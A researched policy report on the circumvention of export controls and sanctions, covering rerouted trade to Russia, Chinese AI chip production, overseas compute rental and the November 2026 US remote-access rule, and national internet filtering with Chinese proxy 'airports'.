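Customs offices classify goods by standard codes and record the value of what crosses the border. After a ban, the sanctioning countries' exports to the target fall. If traders are rerouting goods, exports to the target's neighbours rise at about the same time. The exporting and importing countries' records may also stop matching. A German exporter might declare a sale to Kazakhstan that Kazakh customs never record, because the truck unloaded in Russia.

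In an invented example, Northland bans sales of controller chips to Southland, but Northland's goods for a third country, Eastland, travel by road through Southland.

| Invented figures, controller chips | Year before the ban | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Northland's exports to Southland | $100 million | $10 million |
| Northland's exports to Eastland | $10 million | $42 million |
| Eastland's recorded imports from Northland | $10 million | $26 million |
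| Eastland's exports to Southland | $0 | $12 million |

Northland declared $42 million in exports of controller chips to Eastland. Its exports of other electronics there grew by 20%, so chip sales might have reached $12 million without evasion. The other $30 million is suspicious. Of the declared total, $16 million never arrived in Eastland, and Eastland sent another $12 million on to Southland. Those two routes carried $28 million, which replaced 31% of the $90 million in direct trade that Southland lost. If Southland paid twice the old price, it recovered only 16% of the lost chips.

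*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) applies this logic to monthly exports from the European Union and Britain between 2017 and 2023. It compares trade before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and exports to Russia and its neighbours with exports to the rest of the world. Without the last comparison, a worldwide boom in some product could look like evasion. Exports to Russia more than halved. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, rose by 20% to 45% more than exports of other goods. About half of the abnormal trade with these countries never appeared in their import records.

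Two countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as importers usually including freight and insurance in a shipment's value when exporters usually do not. A sudden change in the gap is stronger evidence of rerouting. After Ukraine blockaded the coal-rich Donbas region in March 2017, Russia reported a sharp rise in anthracite imports from Ukraine, while Ukraine reported exporting none to Russia. Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu, in *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, interpret the gap as Donbas coal travelling through Russia, which then sold more anthracite to Ukraine.

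The method also works better for some countries than others. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Investigation into sanctions violations* notes that a spike in Western exports to Turkey or the United Arab Emirates may include goods bound for other conflict zones. Hong Kong imports so many electronics that even a large diversion to Russia would barely show in its totals.

### How much still reached Russia

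*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the Russian sanctions. It combines Russian customs records with a hand-built list of about 72,000 banned pairs of product and exporting country. Because one country might ban a product that another still allowed, the researchers could compare banned and permitted trade in the same product at the same time. This controls for any wartime jump in demand that affected all suppliers equally.

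Banned trade with Russia fell by 55% on average relative to permitted trade, and by 72% by the end of 2023. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by about 138%. Russian customs forms list both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them, so the researchers could separate rerouting from substitution. Almost all of the increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in countries that had banned their sale to Russia.

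Rerouting made up for only about half of the loss. Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%. Russian companies that had relied on these imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. The researchers found no sign that domestic suppliers had filled the gap.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) reports a much lower figure, with rerouting offsetting less than 10% of the sanctions' impact. The two results are compatible because the lower one covers only goods declared for or passing through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Even on those routes, rerouting replaced more than half of the lost trade for many products.

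The averages obscure a serious failure, because Russia could still buy the goods it most wanted. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence had linked to Russian weapons. Direct shipments of sanctioned semiconductors from sanctioning countries fell almost to zero, but shipments through other countries eventually raised the total value of semiconductor imports to about twice its 2021 level. Some of that increase reflects wartime demand and higher prices, so it does not mean that the controls had no effect.

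Estimates of trade in battlefield goods depend on which records are used. The KSE Institute (2024), a Ukrainian research centre, estimated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the report, almost half came from producers in the sanctioning countries through third countries.

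A later study from the same institute gives a more favourable picture. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of 50 types of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. But the study relied on sales reported by Russia's trading partners, while the earlier one used records of Russian transactions. Partners' reports omit goods declared for another country, such as Kazakhstan, but unloaded in Russia, so imports probably fell by less than the study suggests.

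### The price of getting round the controls

Russia paid high prices for many of these goods. Korhonen and Simola (2025) studied import prices in a Bank of Finland paper, *From sanctions to price surges*, and The Moscow Times (2025) reported their main figures. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared the prices exporters charged Russia and other customers for the same type of product. Lefebvre (2026) repeated the comparison with data up to 2024 in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*.

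| Study | What it compared | Price increase or premium |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Controlled Chinese goods sent to Russia, 2021 to 2024 | 87%, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods, before and after February 2022 | 122% |
| Lefebvre | 50 strategic goods in 2023 | 40% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Chinese prices for Russia and for China's other customers, 2025 | About 300% |
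| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Prices from all of Russia's suppliers and world prices, most of the war | Under 50% |

These figures measure different things, so no single one is the sanctions premium. The 300% figure starts from a high base, because Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021. Russia's non-Chinese suppliers charged little extra for some of the most valuable categories, which lowers the overall premium.

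The value of a country's imports can rise even when it receives fewer goods, because prices have gone up. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value between 2021 and 2024 but fell by 13% in quantity. These figures imply that the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2).

Lower quality can hide the price increase. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the invasion, goods from sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than goods from other countries. Suppose Russia used to buy a German part for $178, when a Chinese version cost $100. If it now pays $178 for the Chinese part, the average import price hasn't changed, but Russia is paying 78% more than the Chinese part used to cost, and the part is probably worse than the German one. This may be why Egorov and colleagues found no unusual rise in the average price of sanctioned products.

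Most of the extra money Russia paid for imports seems to have gone to sellers. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that transport and insurance added only about 3% to Russia's import costs overall. Lefebvre found larger price increases for products that Russia now buys from only a few countries, and concludes that the remaining suppliers used their stronger position to raise their margins. On this view, sanctions put pressure on the target by making it pay more to get around them.

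That argument is persuasive for a civilian economy, where doubling the price of machinery makes whole industries less competitive, but less so for weapons. Atradius, a credit insurer, cites research that found that in 2023 Russia paid 2.2 times the 2021 price for critical parts from the American chip maker Analog Devices, and 2.6 times for those from Texas Instruments. If the parts of this kind in a missile cost $500 in 2021, they would have cost $1,100 to $1,300 in 2023, which is too small an increase to make an army stop producing missiles.

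### CoCom and the satellite controls

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The bloc lost lawful access to the best Western computers and machine tools, and it responded partly by copying them. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964. The bloc's compatible machines, the ES series, went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation.

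CoCom's controls were only one cause of the Soviet lag of seven or eight years. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable electronics in large numbers, and central planning gave them little reason to improve. Copying also tied Soviet engineers to designs that were already ageing by the time they could build them.

CoCom's best-known failure involved only a few machines. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, under false export papers. American officials said the machines helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Others pointed out that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Either way, only a tiny share of trade leaked, and officials could have learned almost nothing about the military damage from the size of that share.

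The United States acted mostly alone when it tightened its controls on satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite, and American companies helped investigate the failure. Congress worried that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so it placed commercial satellites under arms export rules from March 1999. Those rules also covered foreign satellites with controlled American parts.

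China lost access to American satellites and, for about six years, most of its business launching foreign ones. The French manufacturer Alcatel developed a communications satellite that it marketed as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one, Apstar 6, in 2005. China also built larger communications satellites of its own, but the first of a new type failed after launch in 2006, and one it sold to Nigeria broke down in orbit in 2008, after 18 months.

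American manufacturers lost market share in the same years, partly because of the controls and partly because of a slump in telecommunications. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the government to relax the rules for most countries but kept the ban on China. The satellite controls delayed China, but they also gave Alcatel, a European competitor, a reason to design its products without American parts. Chip controls are less vulnerable to that response while the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan cooperate, because no company outside the group is equivalent to Alcatel.

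### China's own AI chips

Unlike Russia, China has a large electronics industry and a government determined to make it self-sufficient. Huawei's Ascend series are the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, makes processors for them.

Early estimates of Huawei's AI chip output were low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 0.8 times the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s, as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China in 2025. However, Huawei may make fewer chips than planned, and raw speed overstates what a chip can do if its memory or software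 is worse.

Chinese companies are gaining customers. In June 2026, Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of it.

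Market share is a poor measure of substitution, though. Suppose a country makes 200,000 chips and imports 800,000, so its own industry has 20% of the market. If imports then fall to 22,000, the domestic share rises to 90% without the country making any more chips. Nvidia's retreat from China would likewise raise Huawei's share even if Huawei's output stayed the same.

Those factories face two bottlenecks. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It can make advanced chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra step takes time and adds a chance of defects. SMIC therefore gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer, at a higher cost.

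The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM of its own without naming a source. The source matters because output can keep growing only if the memory comes from a new Chinese production line.

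The shortage also affects prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported in September that Chinese manufacturers had raised prices for new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months, as memory from global suppliers became more expensive. Software is another obstacle, because developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's chips. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

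It is unclear whether the controls have sped up Chinese chip production or slowed it. CSIS concluded that they accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and Egorov and colleagues cite research that found export controls spurred innovation among the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers. But China set up its state semiconductor fund in 2014, long before the 2022 controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway, and more innovation does not necessarily lead to more chips.

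Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips encourages substitution, because customers who would otherwise have bought American chips give Chinese manufacturers money and experience. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory obstruct substitution by limiting how many chips those manufacturers can make. In 2026 these restrictions still appear to have the stronger effect, since Chinese buyers face scarce memory and rising prices. If China learns to make its own equipment and memory in volume, the balance will shift toward substitution, and the customers gained from the ban will help pay for the expansion.

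### Why AI chips are harder to replace than cheap components

How easily trade moves to a new route depends on the product. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses crude oil as an example of a product that is easy to redirect. In the year after the European embargo and the price cap on Russian oil, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the sanctioning countries fell by about 91%, but other buyers bought enough to keep the total almost unchanged. Specialised inputs are much harder to replace in the short run.

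AI chips are an extreme case of a specialised input. The small components in Russian weapons are stocked by thousands of distributors, and many have close equivalents from other manufacturers. The best AI processors come from far fewer suppliers, so a Chinese buyer who cannot buy them legally must generally use smuggled chips, rent access abroad or accept a weaker Chinese product. Having so few producers might also let governments count chips at the factory, which would be impractical for components that cost a few dollars.

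Price also matters more for AI servers than for missile parts. Doubling the price of the parts in a missile adds a trivial amount, but doubling the price of the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme would cost the buyers another $2.5 billion. High prices also attract smugglers, since a single crate of AI servers can be worth more than a container of ordinary electronics. The premium therefore burdens China but also keeps the trade going.

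A weapons factory can use components a handful at a time, whereas frontier training needs a large cluster of chips with fast connections between them, cooling and a lot of electricity. The finished site is much harder to hide than a box of components, though intelligence agencies cannot easily tell from outside which chips it contains.

Large clusters still need support after delivery because their hardware fails regularly. Their owners need spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the equipment. Nvidia can refuse to help the owner of a smuggled server, but independent repairers can do some of this work, and big Chinese technology companies have capable engineers of their own. The lack of official support is therefore more likely to reduce a cluster's output than to shut it down. The newest systems are harder to maintain without official support because few people outside Nvidia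 and its partners know how to repair them.

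## Renting computing power in another country

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad does not need smugglers or unofficial repairers, because the provider buys the chips lawfully and maintains them. Controls on chip exports govern who receives the hardware and where it goes, but in a rental the hardware stays with the provider and only information crosses the border.

The customer uploads its software and training data, the rented machines train the model, and the customer downloads the finished weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 27 minutes. The customer can then run the model in China on whatever suitable chips it has there.

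Renting is easier to stop than smuggling, because a provider can close an account, while a smuggled chip may keep working for years. But closing the account doesn't remove models the customer has already downloaded.

### Why renting was lawful until November 2026

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters already needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with advanced chips anywhere in the world, so those companies could not simply buy a cluster in Malaysia, but they could rent one from a company that faced no such restriction. Providers still had to screen customers against sanctions lists and observe bans on certain end uses,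 but the rules generally permitted ordinary commercial training, so most of this leakage was lawful.

The bureau could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. It had not historically done so, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in tiers, and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule's country quotas covered mainstream products regardless of their use or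 the size of the customer's cluster. Allied governments also protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it introduced no comparable replacement over the next 18 months.

Pressure to act grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

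### How much computing power China rents

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese companies have probably rented chips in the United States too, but much less information is available about that. Carnegie says they prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

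Much of the Southeast Asian capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November 2026. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, or 35% of the total, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. These totals include American cloud companies and ordinary services such as e-commerce, so they don't measure how much of the industry serves Chinese AI developers.

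Estimates of the rented share are recent and rough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, noted that researchers knew roughly how many chips China made and bought but not how much compute it rented. It also pointed out that H200 licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, even though a customer could rent any number of the more powerful Blackwell chips.

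In October the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The same month ServerNews, a Russian trade site, relayed South China Morning Post figures that put China's overseas cloud access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

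The forecast of one million rented H100-equivalents is about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Renting has therefore probably overtaken smuggling, although the two figures are a year apart. The forecast for 2027 is less reliable. If 2.8 million H100-equivalents are a third of the total, China would have another 5.6 million at home, about three times the stock that Epoch's figures imply for the end of 2025. Both forecasts also came out before the United States restricted the trade.

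### The November 2026 rule

The new restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency collects comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" throughout to mean "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", because an executive order replaced the older terms. It does not mean superintelligence as the Sanders–Casar bill uses the word.

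The rule adds two licence requirements. The data-centre licence depends on who uses the chips, and the five-country licence depends on where they go.

| | Data-centre licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives significant compute to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Shipping advanced chips to the country or transferring them within it |
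| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

The arms-embargoed countries include China. The rule classifies a subsidiary by where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Tencent counts as Chinese. Officials will judge applications for the data-centre licence case by case.

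The United States has no general authority over a Malaysian data centre, so the rule applies to the chips, which remain under American control even when they are built into a foreign-made server. A later change of use also requires a licence, even if the owner had nothing to do with the original export. For example, a company that bought chips to serve local customers must apply for a licence before leasing a large cluster to Alibaba.

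"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

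12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would need about 67 years to perform the 6.4 × 10^26 operations that Epoch estimates were used to train Grok 4. A university project or a modest business service could stay under the threshold, but a serious competitor to the leading American models would exceed it many times over.

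Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions", which would threaten their supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals "contestable".

The exemption for recommender systems covers the software that online shops and social networks use to choose products or videos for each user. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train large language models, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not know which its customer is doing. ByteDance, for example, depends on recommender systems and also trains large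 language models.

The five-country licence is broader in that it affects buyers with no Chinese customers. A Thai company that wants Nvidia chips for Thai hospitals now needs its supplier to obtain a licence, while Amazon or Microsoft may qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion does not remove the need for a data-centre licence. An exporter still needs one to send chips to an American company's site in Malaysia that will supply Alibaba with compute above the threshold.

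The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The old rule would have rationed chips among countries regardless of who used them. Its replacement depends much more on identifying the customer.

### What a data centre has to find out

A provider has to establish who owns its customer, who will end up using the computing power, and whether the customer will pass access on to another business. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) quotes a Thai industry source's example of a company that rents a cluster in Thailand and makes it available to a user in a restricted country. The rule covers such indirect access, which is harder to detect because the provider's contract and invoices may name only the intermediary.

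*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian group. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed, so a check of the tenant's parent company would not have revealed Alibaba's involvement. YTL would have had to ask whose work the machines were doing.

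Company registers also leave gaps. They may list a nominee instead of the real owner, and a firm can have Chinese investors and customers while keeping its headquarters in Singapore. The rule tells data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) explains that when a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Exporters therefore no longer benefit from staying ignorant, but a data centre could still get around the rule by giving a convincing false answer.

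A company could also get round the threshold by splitting up the work. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres, every site would be under the limit, but the company would have 14,000 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. That makes it difficult to train one large model across the 20 sites lawfully, and slow connections would hamper it anyway. Small rentals could still help a developer run a finished model, test variations of a small one or generate training data, because these tasks need much less communication between sites.

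It is also unclear how a data centre should count several Chinese customers. The bureau's explanation refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from one site, their combined total exceeds the threshold, but no single firm's rental does. The law firm considers the threshold and the counting method key subjects for industry comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

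Chips inside the United States may be a larger gap in the controls. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company renting chips that never left the United States. Chinese companies have had reasons to avoid that option, but losing access to rented chips in Southeast Asia could lead them to reconsider.

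The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rule but did not write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. The bureau was already short of staff for tracing physical chips, and it now also has to check corporate ownership and computing contracts around the world.

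### How governments, companies and lenders responded

Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres should comply with US AI chip rules and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said his government had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. A few days earlier, Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres' operations and use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies later in November, Malaysian officials advised operators not to serve them.

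The rule puts pressure on countries to cooperate, because those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. Malaysia could lose chips and export markets if it resists, or Chinese customers if it complies.

Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed them in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "an important step".

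Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Alibaba said it might affect some data centre plans abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move as much as half. Those suppliers cannot keep up with demand, and another part of the November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories run by TSMC and Samsung. The money moved from Nvidia will therefore buy less computing power in China, at least at first.

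Banks reacted within days. Faisal, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes four loans totalling $7.8 billion that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Most of that is one $6.6 billion loan for Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance and others. Reportedly, no deal had collapsed. Lenders may enforce the rule more strictly than the bureau could, since a bank can refuse a doubtful project without proving that anyone broke the law.

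A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to secure the price because they expected Chinese demand. If they cancel those reservations, the megawatts lost will overstate the computing power that Chinese developers lose, since some of that capacity might never have been built.

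Nobody has yet measured how much the rule reduces Chinese access to compute. It is less than three weeks old, existing services are still within their 90 days, and the Chinese companies say they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces it. Reuters reported that the developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot had warned of release cycles lengthening from six months to more than a year. These reports deserve serious attention, but delays so soon after the rule may have other causes, and companies have an interest in blaming Washington.

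The likely delay depends on how much of the lost compute developers can replace. If China lost a third of its compute and replaced none of it, better algorithms would make up the loss in about five months, assuming they halve the compute needed every eight months. The delay would be longer for companies that do most of their frontier training on rented chips, and shorter if they found other providers or split their work into small rentals. Licensing decisions after 17 February will be the first good indication of how much of the trade Washington intends to stop.

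## National internet filtering and shutdowns

A national internet filter lets a state inspect or cut the traffic of everyone in the country, so the state can shut out foreign services whose owners ignore its laws. American rules on rented chips, by contrast, reach a Chinese developer through the company that owns the machines. China has filtered its internet for more than twenty years, and Russia has been building a similar system since 2019. Iran cut most of its people off from the foreign internet twice in 2026. None of these governments built its system mainly to control AI, but their experience is the best evidence of how well a state can keep its population from using an online service.

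### How filters and relays work

Data travels over the internet in packets, each carrying the numerical address of its destination. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden addresses. Equipment at the network operator or the national border drops any packet bound for one of them. This is cheap, but it can also block unrelated services, because large cloud companies host thousands of them on neighbouring or shared addresses. In 2018 Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which kept moving to new addresses. The regulator blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to companies such as Amazon and Hetzner before it gave up, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

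Filters can also block sites by name. A browser has to look up a site's address before it can connect, and the state can make this lookup return a false answer or none. The browser then usually sends the site's name unencrypted as it opens a secure connection. Equipment along the route can read the name and break the connection, even though it cannot read what follows.

A user who hides both the address and the name still produces traffic with recognisable patterns. Video calls, web pages and encrypted tunnels differ in the size and timing of their packets and in the first few bytes they exchange. Deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the packets themselves as well as their addresses, can detect these patterns. The operator can then block the connection or slow it until the user gives up.

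Users can get round these filters with relays such as proxies and VPNs. The user opens an encrypted connection to a computer abroad that is not blacklisted, so the filter detects nothing to block. That computer fetches the forbidden page and sends it back. To stop this, the state has to find the relays. China's filter scans for suspicious traffic and also contacts suspected servers to test whether they behave like relays. Relay operators respond by disguising their traffic as ordinary browsing and replacing blocked addresses.

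Blocking by pattern also blocks some legitimate connections. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 connections go to relays, and a filter detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will block 95 relay connections and 99 legitimate ones. A government can reduce these errors by making the filter less sensitive, but more relay connections will get through.

Whitelisting avoids the problem of recognising relays because the filter blocks everything except an approved list of sites or users. A new relay fails, however well disguised, unless it can pass through something on the list. The filter also blocks any useful service that officials have forgotten or never heard of.

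### China: who gets past the Great Firewall

China's Great Firewall, in operation since 2003, mostly works as a blacklist. Chen and Yang (2018) report in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that between 2015 and 2017 it blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. Most of the foreign internet stayed open, although connections to it were often slow.

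Many people in China get past the firewall by subscribing to commercial relay services called "airports", a name that probably comes from the paper-aeroplane logo of a popular proxy program. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed users, searched for the services and tested some of them. They found 3,431 active airport websites, which is a minimum for the total. One operator may run several sites, and people familiar with the trade told the researchers there were several hundred operators.

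An airport typically has an entry server inside China and an exit server abroad. Of the entry servers the researchers found, 92% were in mainland China. Operators say they connect the two with leased private lines that avoid the congested public route. The researchers could not confirm this, but it fits the speeds they measured. Downloads through airports ran at a median of 132 megabits per second, compared with 64 for direct connections to the same uncensored foreign server. In the slowest hour of the day, the speeds were 72 and 7. Airport customers can therefore get faster connections to permitted foreign sites than people who obey the rules.

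Respondents who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The most popular reasons for choosing a tool were stability, speed and cost. Airports also advertise access to services such as Netflix and ChatGPT. Some of these services themselves refuse customers in China, so the exit server has to make the user appear to be somewhere else. Of 15 airports the researchers tested in August 2025, 13 could reach ChatGPT, 13 Anthropic's Claude and 10 Google's Gemini. Well-known international tools did worse, with the firewall blocking five of the eight they tried.

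However, only two of the 15 airports let through every site the researchers tested. Twelve blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and nine blocked foreign news outlets. Running an airport is illegal, and Habib and colleagues suspect that some operators block the most sensitive material to attract less attention, while others share the government's views. Foreign AI models are easier to reach through airports than foreign news outlets are.

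The authorities often take down individual airports (paid proxy services), and customers report keeping a second subscription as a backup. The trade survives because new operators can set up quickly with free software. About 95% of the sites run on one of the same two packages, so a single security flaw could expose the customers of hundreds of businesses. Most airports also accept Alipay or WeChat Pay, which tie payments to real identities.

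Of the survey's 1,667 respondents, 55% used airports, but that share may not hold for Chinese internet users in general, or even for those who get past the firewall. A trusted organisation in the anti-censorship community recruited the respondents in late 2024 through X, Telegram and a specialist forum on GitHub. X and Telegram are blocked in China, so many respondents had to get past the firewall to see the invitation. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 55% said they ran their own relays, a sign of unusual technical skill. The researchers acknowledge this bias but do not expect it to favour airports over other tools.

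Surveying people who already bypass the firewall cannot show whether others are unable to do so or don't want to. Chen and Yang separated these possibilities with an experiment. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities without mentioning censorship. They set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool and offered a randomly chosen two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best available, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

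Only 53% of the students who received the offer and nothing else activated the tool for bypassing censorship, even after six reminders. The researchers also gave 100 randomly chosen students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so the low take-up of the tool probably wasn't due to students missing the message. About 14% of those who activated the tool soon stopped using it regularly. Among those who kept using it, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

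At the more prestigious university, 22% of students already had a tool for bypassing the firewall. Applying the experiment's rates to 100 students there gives a rough idea of how much the firewall's technology achieved on its own.

| Out of 100 students | Number |
|---|---|
| Already getting past the firewall | 22 |
| Would start, and continue, if access were free and easy | 36 |
| Would not use it even then, or would soon stop | 42 |
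| Of the 36 new users, would regularly read foreign news | Fewer than 2 |

Cost and inconvenience were keeping about a third of the students from using the tool, and most of the others were not interested. But the students who did use it spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on services such as Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They wanted useful or entertaining services much more than political news. A general-purpose AI model is more like Google than a newspaper, so the experiment probably understates how many students would want one today.

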